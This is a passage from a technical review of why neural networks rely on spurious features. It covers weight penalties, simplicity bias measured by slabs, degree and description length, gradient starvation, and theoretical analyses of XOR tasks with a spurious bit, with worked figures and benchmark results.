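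With unlimited data $\tau$ equals $\lambda$. For $\rho = 0.8$ the values are:

| Effective penalty $\tau$ | $\mathcal{C}$ when $B = 1$ | $\mathcal{C}$ when $B = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

A moderate penalty moves weight onto the background, especially when the background is large. A very strong penalty shrinks $\mathcal{C}$ along with all the outputs, which leaves the model of little use.

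Bombari and Mondelli prove upper bounds that extend this to many features. One bound rises with the largest eigenvalue of the background's covariance matrix. It falls as the background varies more independently of the core, which corresponds to the term $(1-\rho^2)B^2$ above. They interpret a background with a few dominant directions as simple because its pixels vary together. To test this, they partly whitened the backgrounds of CIFAR-10 images of boats and trucks. $\mathcal{C}$ was smaller when the largest direction accounted for a smaller share of the variance.

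The ordinary test loss rose at the same time, since boats in the test set also tend to have blue backgrounds. Bombari and Mondelli prove a related trade-off in choosing $\lambda$. If the core features are uncorrelated with equal variance and there are enough examples per feature, the penalty that minimizes the ordinary test loss lies in a range where $\mathcal{C}$ is positive and still increasing. Someone who tunes the penalty on familiar data will therefore choose a model that partly uses the background, even though the best possible predictor ignores it.

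Their last theorem connects this to overparameterized models. A random-features model passes the input through a very wide layer of fixed random weights and trains only the weights after it. If there are many more units than examples, the model's predictions approach those of ridge regression on the original input with the penalty

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\, N}\,\lambda,$$

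where $N$ is the number of units, $\mu_1$ measures the linear part of the units' response and $\tilde\mu^2$ the nonlinear part. The first term remains when $\lambda$ is zero, so a wide model behaves as if it had a penalty even when it has none. In a simulation with $d = 400$ and $n = 2{,}000$, units with a typical S-shaped response had $\tilde\lambda$ of about 0.05, and the unpenalized model learned a clear spurious correlation. Nearly linear units had a value of about 0.005, and $\mathcal{C}$ was close to zero. A trained two-layer network also kept a substantial $\mathcal{C}$ without any penalty, although the theorem does not cover networks whose first layer is trained.

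### How far the interventions identify a cause

In the model of Bombari and Mondelli, replacing the weight penalty with an output penalty removes the shortcut. With unlimited data, the solution is the true weights divided by $1 + \lambda$, which puts no weight on the background at any $\lambda$. The only cause of the shortcut there was a preference for small weights, which the output penalty removes. In the example with the noisy shape, the same penalty causes the failure. So a loss that favours equal margins can work where the learner uses the background because it is large, but not where the background reduces the variation in the margins.

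Even where the new losses succeed, they may do so for another reason. In the main simulation of Puli and colleagues, standard training probably failed because it was still far from the max-margin classifier (see the section on memorization). The new losses probably succeeded there because their minimum is at finite weights, which gradient descent can reach quickly. A simulation with 20 exceptions and $d = 800$ would be a better test of the max-margin explanation.

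The benchmark results are fair evidence for a weaker conclusion, that a preference for small weights contributes to the problem on Waterbirds. The improvements there came from two different interventions, one on the loss and one on the features, and both reduce the advantage of large features. The results do not show that margin maximization specifically is the cause, since ridge regression also favors small weights but does not maximize a margin. Theorem 2 does not apply to these networks because they had far more weights than examples, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds still reached only about 80%.

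## Simplicity: preferring the less complex rule

In the linear models of the earlier sections, the rule that uses the background is no simpler than the rule that uses the shape. In real photographs, it can be much simpler. "Mostly green" is a shorter rule than one that recognizes a cow from any angle. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to use a simpler rule when several fit the data.

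Researchers first used the preference for simple rules to explain why networks with far more parameters than examples still do well on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, argued that it also explains why networks fail after a distribution shift. They hypothesized that spurious features tend to be the simple ones. They also complained that the notion of simplicity in this literature "remains vague", so this section begins with definitions.

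### Four measures of complexity

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy with that feature.

**Projection dimension.** In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) count the input directions that affect a network's predictions. They say a network shows simplicity bias when this number is small, even though another network could do nearly as well using only the remaining directions.

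Any function of bits coded as $+1$ and $-1$ is a sum of products of bits, and its degree is the largest number of bits in one product. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) hypothesised that gradient descent favours low-degree functions when one bit never varies in training. If the label is $x_1x_2$ and $x_2$ is always $+1$ in training, the lowest-degree rule that fits the training data is $x_1$, which is wrong whenever $x_2$ is $-1$. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) extends the hypothesis to other unseen parts of the input space.

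The **description length** of a rule is the number of bits in the shortest program that states it. No algorithm can compute it in general, so researchers estimate it, for instance from the size of the smallest network that can memorize the labels.

The first three measures often disagree:

| Rule | Linear pieces | Dimension | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sign of one number | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five alternating bands along one number | 4 | 1 | Not defined |
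| Majority vote of three bits | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Whether the product of three bits is positive | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Whether a point lies inside a circle | Many | 2 | Not defined |

The product of three bits has dimension 1 because it depends only on their sum. Majority and product have the same degree but different numbers of linear pieces. The first four rules all have the same dimension.

### Slabs and joined images

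Shah and colleagues built datasets from two kinds of feature, each of which determines the label perfectly on its own. In a linear feature, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between $-1$ and $-0.1$. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate in five bands along the line, so a classifier needs four linear pieces.

Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network used on a dataset with one linear feature and 49 independent 5-slab features. They randomized a feature by replacing its value in each test example with the value from another example chosen at random. They then measured AUC, which scores how well the outputs rank one class above the other, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Randomizing the linear feature lowered the AUC of a network with 2,000 hidden units to 0.50. Randomizing all 49 slab features left the AUC at 1.00, as did randomizing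 249 of them in a larger version of the dataset. Without the linear feature, networks easily learned the slab features from the same number of examples.

A feature's complexity matters relative to that of the other available features. Another dataset had one feature with five slabs and 49 features with seven slabs each, and this time the networks relied entirely on the 5-slab feature.

Shah and colleagues ran a test with images that each joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class had zeros above cars, and the other had ones above trucks. Four standard image networks scored 100%. Randomizing the digits reduced them to chance, but randomizing the photographs made no difference, even though one of these networks reached 95.4% with the photographs alone.

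These results are more extreme than any in the linear models. When the two features of the four-point dataset always agree, the max-margin classifier with $B = 1$ divides its weight equally between them, but here the complex feature gets essentially no weight. The slabs are better evidence of a preference for simplicity than the images because all the synthetic features span the same range, whereas a white digit on black may be more available than a truck for reasons other than the complexity of the rule.

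The training data so far had no exceptions to the linear rule, so networks were not penalized for ignoring the complex features. Shah and colleagues therefore made the linear feature uninformative for 10% of the examples, which limits it to 95% accuracy, and included 49 perfectly predictive 7-slab features. Networks of six sizes classified between 94% and 95% of test examples correctly. Randomizing the slab features did not change this accuracy, but randomizing the linear feature reduced it to 50%. The same networks classified 98% to nearly 100% of the 40,000 training examples correctly, so they must have memorized most of the exceptions instead of learning any of the 49 rules that would have classified them correctly.

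### Why the first steps ignore a slab

Shah and colleagues prove a theorem about a smaller version of this task. The first input equals the label. The second is a 3-slab feature, which is 0 for negative examples and $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability for positive ones. The other $d-2$ inputs are random noise. The network has one hidden layer of $k$ ReLU units whose output weights are fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt{k}$. They train it on the hinge loss, which is 1 minus the margin when the margin is below 1 and 0 otherwise.

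The theorem requires small random starting weights and at least on the order of $d^2$ training examples. It guarantees that after a constant number of steps, test error is close to zero, each unit's weight on the linear input is about $2/\sqrt{k}$ in size, and its weight on the slab is smaller by a factor of at least order $\sqrt{d}$.

The reason is visible in a single gradient step. For a unit with output weight $v$, a step of size $\eta$ changes each input weight by $\eta v$ times the average of $yx$, where examples on which the unit is inactive, about half of them, contribute zero. For the linear input, $yx$ is always 1, so the weight grows by $\eta v/2$ per step. For the slab input, $yx$ is 0 for negative examples and averages to 0 over the positive ones, so the weight does not grow. After about $4/\eta$ steps the linear weight is $2v$, the margins have reached roughly 1, and training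 stops.

In the theorem, a simple feature is thus one whose average differs between the classes. Early training does not increase the network's reliance on the slab feature because its positive and negative values cancel, and the hinge loss stops driving updates before anything can break this symmetry. With the logistic loss, training would continue, and the theorem does not cover what happens then.

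### The widest margin of a wide network

Morwani and colleagues study the end of training instead, for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. Such a network can train in a rich or a lazy regime, depending on the scale of its starting weights. In the rich regime, the hidden units change substantially and learn directions suited to the data, while in the lazy regime they barely change and the neural tangent kernel stays fixed.

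The theorem for the rich regime concerns data whose features are independent given the label. One feature separates the classes linearly, and its value is at least $\gamma \ge 1$ away from zero in every example. No other feature separates them linearly, because each can be 0 for negative examples and either $+1$ or $-1$ for positive ones. At least one of these other features still determines the label. If gradient descent with tiny steps converges, every unit in the resulting network responds only to the linear feature, however many other features there are.

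The limit is again a max-margin solution, with a cost in place of the weight norm. To get the cost, multiply the size of each unit's output weight by the length of its input weights and bias, and add up the products. With $\gamma = 1$, the linear feature gives every example a margin of 1 through the function

$$\tfrac12\,\text{ReLU}(x+1) - \tfrac12\,\text{ReLU}(1-x),$$

at a cost of $\sqrt2$, or 1.41. The cheapest way to get the same margin from a 3-slab feature is

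$$2\,\text{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(-x) - 1,$$

at a cost of 5. Having more slab features does not reduce this cost, because their random signs cancel when a unit combines them.

This seems to contradict Shah and colleagues, who say that networks give up margin by ignoring the slabs. By margin, they mean the distance an input must move to cross the boundary, and a classifier that averages many slabs does have a larger margin in that sense. But training favours a large output relative to the size of the weights, and the linear feature gives a larger margin by that measure.

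The advantage also depends on scale. If the linear feature has size $\gamma$ below 1, the complexity of a rule that uses it alone is $\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}/\gamma$, which exceeds 5 once $\gamma$ is below about 0.2. A strong complex feature therefore has the advantage over a simple one that is faint enough. For the lazy regime, Morwani and colleagues prove a similar result only for a special dataset in which the linear feature is at least seven times as large as each other feature.

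They also tested whether a network trained on real data depends on only a few directions in its input. They trained a one-hidden-layer network on the 2,048 outputs of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and identified the few directions that mattered most. They then combined one image's components along those directions with the remaining components of another image.

| Dataset (rich regime) | Directions kept | Predictions changed by replacing the rest | Accuracy | Accuracy of a new network without those directions |
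|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3 | 6.8% | 90.3% | 89.9% |
| Digits joined to photographs | 1 | 5.4% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| ImageNet | 150 | 13.1% | 72.0% | 69.6% |

In the lazy regime the dependence was less clear-cut. On Waterbirds, replacing everything but six directions changed 20.7% of predictions.

This shows that the networks use few directions and leave other useful ones unused, but not that the chosen directions are simpler or that they describe the background. A linear classifier uses exactly one direction regardless of what it has learned, and the outputs of a pretrained network are so redundant that a second classifier can probably do well without that direction.

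### Data that no straight line can separate

In both theorems, a linear rule was available. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, drop that requirement and consider networks that start with very small weights. At first the outputs are close to zero, so every example contributes equally to the gradient and the hidden units do not influence one another. A unit with input weights in direction $v$ then grows exponentially at a rate of $|G(v)|$, where

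$$G(v) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_i y_i\,\text{ReLU}(v\cdot x_i).$$

Units also turn towards directions where this rate is higher. Suppose $|G|$ has two peaks, 0.10 and 0.08, and that units start at size 0.0001. By the time a unit at the higher peak has grown to size 1, a unit at the lower peak has reached only 0.16. If both start at 0.00000001, the unit at the lower peak has reached only 0.025. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that as the starting weights shrink, only units at the highest peaks matter, and that the number of these peaks depends on the data, not on the width of the network.

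For example, suppose points near $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ have positive labels and points near $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ have negative labels. If a four-unit network converges as it did in the simulations, then in the limit of long training a network with thousands of hidden units keeps only four directions, one for each cluster, and loses whatever else its random starting weights contained.

They tested this on joined images with ten classes, in which each digit always appeared with the same kind of object. They periodically froze a ResNet-18 during training and fitted a linear classifier to its last layer, using new images in which the digits and objects no longer matched. This classifier identified the object at most about 45% of the time, compared with about 90% for a network trained on the photographs alone. Its accuracy fell by about 8 points between passes 64 and 256. Accuracy did not fall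 when the classifier was fitted without a penalty on its weights, but the weights had to be roughly 50 times as large. The network apparently still represented the object, but very weakly.

Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest stopping training early, whereas longer training on the four-point dataset reduced reliance on the background. The two results are compatible because the four-point dataset contains exceptions, which keep moving the weights towards the invariant feature, and these joined images contained none.

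### Paying for the rule and for its errors

None of this says how much accuracy a learner will give up for simplicity. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give an explicit exchange rate. They imagine sending someone the labels of $N$ training examples whose inputs the recipient already has. The sender first transmits a rule and then corrects its errors, so the message has an expected length of

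$$L(\text{rule}) + N \times (\text{average bits per label, given the rule}).$$

The theory is that a trained network uses the rule with the shortest total message, which consists of a description of the rule followed by a description of the data given that rule. The first part has a fixed length for each rule, while the second grows with the amount of data, so the best rule can change as data accumulates.

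Suppose a background rule takes 10 bits to state and is wrong on 5% of examples, and a shape rule takes 500 bits and is never wrong. Correcting a 5% error rate costs

$$0.05\log_2\frac{1}{0.05} + 0.95\log_2\frac{1}{0.95} = 0.286 \text{ bits per label}.$$

The shape rule takes 490 more bits to state than the background rule, so its total description is shorter only when there are more than $490/0.286$, or about 1,700, examples. The background rule takes 296 bits in total with 1,000 examples and 1,442 with 5,000.

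| Error rate of the background rule | Bits per label | Examples at break-even | Exceptions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.286 | 1,700 | 86 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 6,100 | 61 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 43,000 | 43 |

The number of examples at break-even varies by a factor of 25, but the number of exceptions varies only by a factor of two. Roughly speaking, the number of exceptions this kind of learner has met matters much more than their share of the data.

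More data can also do harm. Suppose the shape rule is right only 85% of the time, the background rule is right 75% of the time, and a third rule uses an unreliable cue that takes 5,000 bits to state but predicts every training label. By the same calculation, the learner uses the background up to about 2,400 examples, the shape from there to about 7,400, and the unreliable cue after that. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the data can sometimes protect a model. The last switch fits the oldest explanation of spurious features, which is that the learner uses the cue because it carries extra information about the training labels. Here the switch happens only once there is enough data to outweigh the cue's complexity.

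Marty and colleagues tested both switches on coloured digits. In one version, the digit determined the label and colour matched the label 75% of the time. In the other, the digit predicted the label correctly 85% of the time and colour was uninformative by itself, but a pattern of pixels along the edge showed which colour went with which label. Using colour then meant memorizing the patterns, sometimes 100 or more. To estimate the complexity of each rule, they trained networks on data in which only that feature was informative and added up the excess loss on new examples until learning levelled off. A rule is simple by this measure if a network learns it from few examples.

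Across many settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts an abrupt switch. Marty and colleagues also acknowledge that the theory does not yet handle rules that mix several partly predictive features. They used only small fully connected networks because the estimates require training so many networks.

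The noisy slab experiment of Shah and colleagues is a harder test of the theory. The linear feature left 10% of 40,000 labels undetermined, which at one bit each is 4,000 bits. A 7-slab rule needs a direction in 50 dimensions and six thresholds, or about 560 bits at ten bits per number. An ideal compressor would have switched to the slab rule long before 40,000 examples, but the networks did not. The theory can hold only if these networks need far more bits to encode the rule than a programmer would. That is possible, since a network that stayed at chance for its first 4,000 examples would already have used 4,000 bits to encode their labels. But the theory's predictions then depend on measuring the number of bits with the learner in question.

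### When the measures disagree

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes a case where two rules tie by one measure but not by another. A Transformer was trained to report whether 20 bits were all 1. Half of the training examples were all ones, and the rest had a single 0, always among the first 15 bits. The last five bits were always 1, so checking only the first 15 worked as well in training as checking all 20. The question was which rule the network would apply when a 0 appeared among the last five.

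"The sum of the first 15 bits minus 14" and "the sum of all 20 bits minus 19" both give the right answer on the training inputs, and both have degree 1. The refined degree measure, which breaks ties by total weight, ranks the first rule as simpler, but that rule ignores the last five bits and fails on the new inputs. By description length, a rule that checks all 20 bits is simpler, because "look for a 0 anywhere" is one line of code in a small language designed to mirror what Transformers compute easily, and restricting the search takes extra code. The Transformer got 100% of the new inputs right. Fully connected networks did not behave this way, so which rule counts as simple depends on the architecture.

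Simplicity cannot explain why the learner uses the background in the example with uneven shapes from the section on geometry. The shape-only classifier and the max-margin classifier, which also uses the background, each have one linear piece and one dimension. The max-margin classifier is, if anything, longer to describe because it has two nonzero weights. Gradient descent selects it because its weights are smaller. Counting small weights as a form of simplicity would make "gradient descent prefers simple rules" a restatement of the max-margin theorem.

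Work on optimizers sometimes blurs the same distinction between simplicity and availability. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with Muon, an optimizer that learns different features at more even rates. Both were used to classify handwritten digits with a spurious pixel added. Gradient descent gave better results when the pixel was faint, and Muon did when it was bright. The paper attributes both outcomes to simplicity bias, but changing the brightness changed the pixel's availability, while the rule "check that pixel" kept the same number of pieces.

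### Is "simple" defined after the fact?

Researchers could call a background simple just because a network relies on it. To avoid this circular reasoning, they have to measure complexity independently of which feature the network uses.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, compared four properties of drawn shapes. They first trained networks on images in which all four properties predicted the label perfectly. Three architectures relied mainly on colour, and the ResNet used the others in the order scale, shape, orientation. To explain this order, they looked for the smallest ResNet that could memorize the labels given by each property alone. Colour needed 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while a network with 273,000 parameters still could not memorize the orientation labels. This matches the ResNet's order of preference exactly, which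 is decent evidence because there are 24 possible orders. But it is only one ranking of four items, and they estimated the complexity after they knew the preferences.

Scimeca and colleagues explain the match using earlier theoretical work on networks with randomly chosen weights. According to that work, the probability that a network computes a function $f$ is at most about $2^{-aK(f)+b}$, where $K(f)$ is the function's description length and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Solutions that use colour would then fill much more of the space of possible weights. In support, they started training at increasing distances from a solution based on each property and found that the colour solutions were the hardest to leave. In this test, however, shape ranked ahead of scale.

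*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) used small classifiers on a language model's internal representation to estimate description lengths for a target feature and a spurious one. In one sentiment task, the spurious feature had a length of 171 and the target feature 907. In another, the spurious feature had a length of 897 and the target feature 159. Fine-tuning favoured whichever feature was easier to extract, as indicated by a shorter description length.

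A measure of simplicity is more convincing still if it predicts the effect of changing the task. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* reports that writing the answer to an addition problem backwards shortens the program a Transformer needs, because each carry then depends on digits it has already written. With the same formatting aids, most models trained to write answers backwards on sums of more than 40 digits solved 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries, but models that wrote answers forwards could not. Finding the shortest program for a given training set is probably intractable, according to the paper, so researchers have to guess it.

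*What they do when in doubt* (2020) compares two rules that fit the same training data by how compactly a trained learner can encode new examples labelled according to each. This is a good way to detect a preference, but using the result to explain that preference would be circular. Marty and colleagues avoid this by measuring each feature in isolation and predicting what happens when the features compete. Their notion of simplicity is still close to availability, since both describe how readily a particular network learns a feature.

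It is often unclear how to measure simplicity bias on ordinary photographs. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) argues that earlier measures, including projection dimension and the accuracy gap between spurious and invariant features, all rely on carefully controlled datasets. It proposes a measure based on frequency instead.

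## Competition between features during training

In Shah and colleagues' theorem, the network stops learning once the linear feature gives every example enough margin, so it never learns the slab feature. This is an extreme case of gradient starvation, in which learning one feature slows the learning of another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

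Suppose every training example contains a feature equal to its label, and 10% of the examples also contain a second feature equal to the label. If a linear classifier is trained from zero weights with the exponential loss and small gradient steps, its weight on the second feature is 0.53 at time 1,000, compared with 4.6 if the first feature were absent. By that time, the first feature has given every example a margin of about 6.9, so each example contributes about a thousandth as much to the gradient as it did at the start.

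### Strong features and weak ones

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) defines the effect for networks so wide that the neural tangent kernel stays fixed. The output is then a linear function of the weights $\theta$. The paper builds a matrix with one row per training example, containing the gradient of the output multiplied by the example's label, and takes its singular value decomposition, $U S V^\top$. Row $j$ of $V^\top$ is a direction in the space of weights, which the paper calls a feature. The feature's strength $s_j$ is the matching diagonal entry of $S$, and column $j$ of $U$ gives the amount of the feature in each example. The squared strengths are the eigenvalues of the kernel, so the network learns strong features fastest. Its response $z_j$ to feature $j$ is the sum of the examples' margins, each multiplied by the amount of the feature in that example.

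Training minimizes the logistic loss plus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if raising $s_i^2$ lowers the response to $j$ at the minimum. Theorem 2 concerns two features that overlap slightly:

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} \sqrt{1-\delta^2} & -\delta \\ \delta & \sqrt{1-\delta^2} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad s_1 > s_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \frac{dz_2^*}{ds_1^2} < 0.$$

Making the stronger feature even stronger therefore lowers the response to the weaker one. With $\delta = 0.2$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $s_2 = 1$, the response to the second feature falls from 1.27 at $s_1 = 1$ to 0.56 at $s_1 = 10$. This happens because the second example contains a little of the first feature, which raises that example's margin and so reduces how much it increases the response to the second feature. A smaller effect works in the opposite direction, because the second feature slightly lowers the first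 example's margin, which matters less as that margin grows.

With squared error, the response to each feature would not depend on the strength of the other. This dependence comes from the logistic loss, which is why Pezeshki and colleagues proposed the squared output penalty discussed earlier. Their theorem shows which way the effect goes but not how large it is. It also applies to directions in the kernel, which may not correspond to recognizable features such as shape or background.

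The illustration is a two-moons task, in which a network with 500 hidden units separates two curved clusters of points in a plane. When the clusters overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When a small shift left a horizontal gap of 0.1 between the clusters, the network learned to separate them by the horizontal coordinate alone. Longer training, weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and the Adam optimizer all failed to restore the curved boundary.

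In that task, the easy feature classifies every training point correctly. In datasets where it misclassifies some points, whether the network learns the invariant feature from them depends on how many there are.

### A label that no linear rule can produce

LaBonte and Muthukumar answer this question for a task with a simple spurious feature and a harder invariant one. Each input consists of $d$ bits coded as $+1$ or $-1$. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two bits, $y = -x_1x_2$, which is $+1$ when they differ. Neither bit alone gives any information about the label. The third bit is the spurious feature and equals the label with probability $p$. The other $d-3$ bits are random.

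The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and both layers start with small weights and train together on the logistic loss. Four units are enough to ignore the spurious bit completely:

$$\tfrac12\big[\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)-\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\text{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)\big].$$

Every training step uses a batch of new examples, so the network cannot reduce the loss by memorizing exceptions. The invariant bits also have the same distribution in both groups, so neither group is harder to classify by XOR.

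LaBonte and Muthukumar show in Theorem 3.2 that after a number of steps of order $\ln(d)/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, accuracy is at least $1 - d^{-C}$ on the majority and at most $d^{-C}$ on the minority, for some constant $C$. This holds with probability at least $1 - d^{-C}$. Margalit Glasgow had earlier proved that such a network learns XOR in about this many steps when there is no spurious feature. With moderately small starting weights, the number of steps in Theorem 3.2 is smaller than Glasgow's by a factor of $\ln\ln d$. With very small starting weights the two numbers match, but the batches must be much larger, and LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that such small weights slow the learning of XOR even more.

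### Why the spurious weight grows first

The proof divides training into three phases. In Phase Ia, which is very short, each unit's weight on the spurious bit takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. In Phase Ib, the spurious weights grow exponentially until they determine the network's predictions. In Phase II, which takes up most of training, the spurious weights grow more slowly, while the weights on the invariant bits stay close to their starting size.

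The spurious bit's advantage appears in the first gradient step. As in the slab task, a unit with output weight $a$ changes its weight on bit $j$ by $\eta a$ times the average of $y x_j$, counting inactive examples as zero. For the spurious bit, this average is about $p - \tfrac12$, since the unit is active on half the examples. For the first bit, $y x_1 = -x_2$, which averages to zero over all the data. The average with inactive examples counted as zero differs from this only because the unit's starting weight on $x_2$ makes it active slightly more often for one value of $x_2$.

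In LaBonte and Muthukumar's main simulation, $d = 100$, $p = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.05$. If a unit's weights have total length $\theta$ at the start, a typical weight on one bit is $0.1\theta$. The spurious weight moves by $0.02\theta$ per step, so a typical weight that started with the wrong sign reverses in about five steps. The weight on the first bit moves by only about $0.002\theta$ per step. The ratio between these step sizes grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Once the spurious weight and the output weight have matching signs, each grows faster as the other gets larger, so both grow exponentially. The invariant weights can also grow exponentially, but they start far behind.

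### How large majority margins suppress XOR

By the end of Phase Ib, majority examples have a margin of about $\gamma$ and minority examples about $-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is an average of the squared spurious weights. Majority examples now pull on the weights with strength $1/(1+e^{\gamma})$ and minority examples with strength $1/(1+e^{-\gamma})$. The groups pull the spurious weights in opposite directions, and the two pulls balance when

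$$\gamma = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Both groups pull the invariant weights in the same direction, but their combined pull is now much weaker. At the balance point, each majority example pulls with strength $1-p$ and each minority example with strength $p$, for an average of $2p(1-p)$. The average was one half at the start, so the pull has fallen to $4p(1-p)$ times its original value. That is 36% for $p = 0.9$, 4% for $p = 0.99$ and 0.4% for $p = 0.999$. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) derives this factor by assuming that one part of the network has already learned the spurious feature as well as possible while the rest still has outputs near zero.

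LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that suppression occurs without assuming such a division. But their proof requires the spurious weights to keep growing until $\gamma$ reaches about $\ln\ln d$, so the balance point must lie beyond that value. The minority share $1-p$ must therefore be much smaller than $1/\ln d$, which means it shrinks to zero as the dimension grows. When $d$ is one million, $1/\ln d$ is about 7%. The analysis of Phase I also covers a fixed minority share, so the network first learns to follow the spurious bit in that case too.

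### When the minority share stays fixed

With a fixed minority share, the spurious weights can overshoot the balance point and then shrink, which relieves the suppression. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with larger minorities, several units started learning XOR at around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. The units split into two sets, one with large invariant weights and one with large spurious weights. The first set had more units when the minority was larger, but the second set never disappeared.

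Their Lemma 5.1 estimates the delay for an idealized single unit. Suppose the spurious weight has settled at $\sqrt{\gamma^*}$, where $\gamma^* = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the output weight has the same size. While the invariant weight is too small to affect the margins, it grows exponentially at the rate

$$R = 2p(1-p)\,\gamma^*.$$

Starting from $w_0$, it catches up with the spurious weight at time

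$$\tau^* = \frac{\ln(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0)}{R}.$$

At that moment the unit starts to classify minority examples correctly. For $w_0 = 0.01$ the formula gives:

| Minority share | Spurious weight | Growth rate of invariant weight | Crossing time | Steps at $\eta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.48 | 0.396 | 13 | 250 |
| 0.01 | 2.14 | 0.091 | 59 | 1,180 |
| 0.001 | 2.63 | 0.014 | 404 | 8,070 |

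Reducing the minority share tenfold makes the delay about five to seven times as long. The starting weight matters much less. Reducing it by a factor of 100 roughly doubles the first crossing time and increases the last by about 80%.

The lemma is unreliable when the correlation is weak. For a minority share of 0.4, it gives a crossing time of 21, longer than for a share of 0.1. This happens because the lemma ties the output weight to the spurious weight, so a weaker spurious feature gives the unit a smaller output weight, which slows the growth of the invariant weight. In a real network, other units could have large output weights. LaBonte and Muthukumar present the lemma as an idealization and leave open the full dynamics for a fixed share.

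### Harder features and slower learning

Qiu and colleagues varied the difficulty of both the spurious and the invariant feature in experiments with a small network that saw new examples throughout training. Some of these features were parities, which are products of several bits. At the start of training, the gradient towards a parity shrinks by about a factor of $\sqrt{n}$ for each additional bit, where $n$ is the number of inputs. A 4-bit spurious feature therefore has a much larger initial gradient than a 10-bit invariant one.

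Simpler spurious features generally delayed the invariant feature more, but even a spurious feature nearly as complex as the invariant one caused some delay. The agreement rate $p$ had little effect on the delay up to a threshold, above which the delay rose sharply. Even at $p = 0.99$, the network eventually learned the invariant feature perfectly. When the training set was limited, slower learning coincided with worse final performance.

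The spurious feature also persisted after the network had learned the invariant one. Suppose the invariant part of the network contributes $\gamma_c$ to each margin, and the spurious part adds $\gamma_s$ on the majority and subtracts it on the minority. For $p = 0.9$, the $\gamma_s$ that minimizes Qiu and colleagues' loss formula falls from 2.20 when $\gamma_c = 0$ to 1.10 when $\gamma_c$ is very large, although they write that it goes to zero as $\gamma_c$ grows without limit. The background weight in the four-point dataset also settled at 1.10. The spurious contribution matters less over time only because the invariant one outgrows it. When $p$ was about 0.6, however, the spurious feature did fade from the network's internal representation.

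Qiu and colleagues also used staircase features, which depend on the sign of a sum such as $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ and which a network can learn one term at a time. The networks learned the spurious and invariant staircases concurrently, rather than the spurious one first. This is a problem for methods that stop training early and treat the misclassified examples as the minority.

### Telling the groups apart early

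Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, studied when an early stop does reveal the minority. In their model, each input is the sum of an invariant vector $v_c$, a spurious vector $v_s$ and noise, with all the invariant and spurious vectors perpendicular. A two-layer network trained on the squared error behaves almost like a linear model at first. Their Theorem 4.1 shows that the contributions of both features to the output grow in proportion to time during this period. For two balanced classes, the rates are proportional to

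$$\|v_c\|^2 \quad \text{(invariant)}, \qquad (2p-1)\|v_s\|^2 \quad \text{(spurious)}.$$

At $p = 0.95$, the spurious feature contributes more than the invariant feature if its vector is at least 6% longer. If the spurious contribution is also large compared with the noise, then within each class the outputs for majority and minority examples form two separate clusters.

A second theorem describes the network once this nearly linear model has converged. Let $R_c$ and $R_s$ be the noise in the invariant and spurious features, each divided by the length of that feature's vector. When the minority is a vanishing share of the data, the invariant feature contributes at most about $\sqrt2\,R_s/R_c$ to the output on a majority example. If the invariant feature is ten times as noisy as the spurious one by this measure, the bound is about 0.14, compared with a perfect output of 1. Much of this effect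 comes from the least-squares preference for less noisy features, described earlier, so it differs from the XOR result, where the invariant bits have no noise. Yang and colleagues also argue that the spurious contribution lasts throughout training, but their theorems cover only the early period.

Spare, a method based on the first result, clusters each class by the network's outputs after one or two passes through the training data, then samples the smaller clusters more often. On Waterbirds, it reached 91.6% worst-group accuracy, compared with 62.6% for standard training. It also revealed an unplanned shortcut in a subset of ImageNet, where the network associated green leaves with insects and misclassified many frogs.

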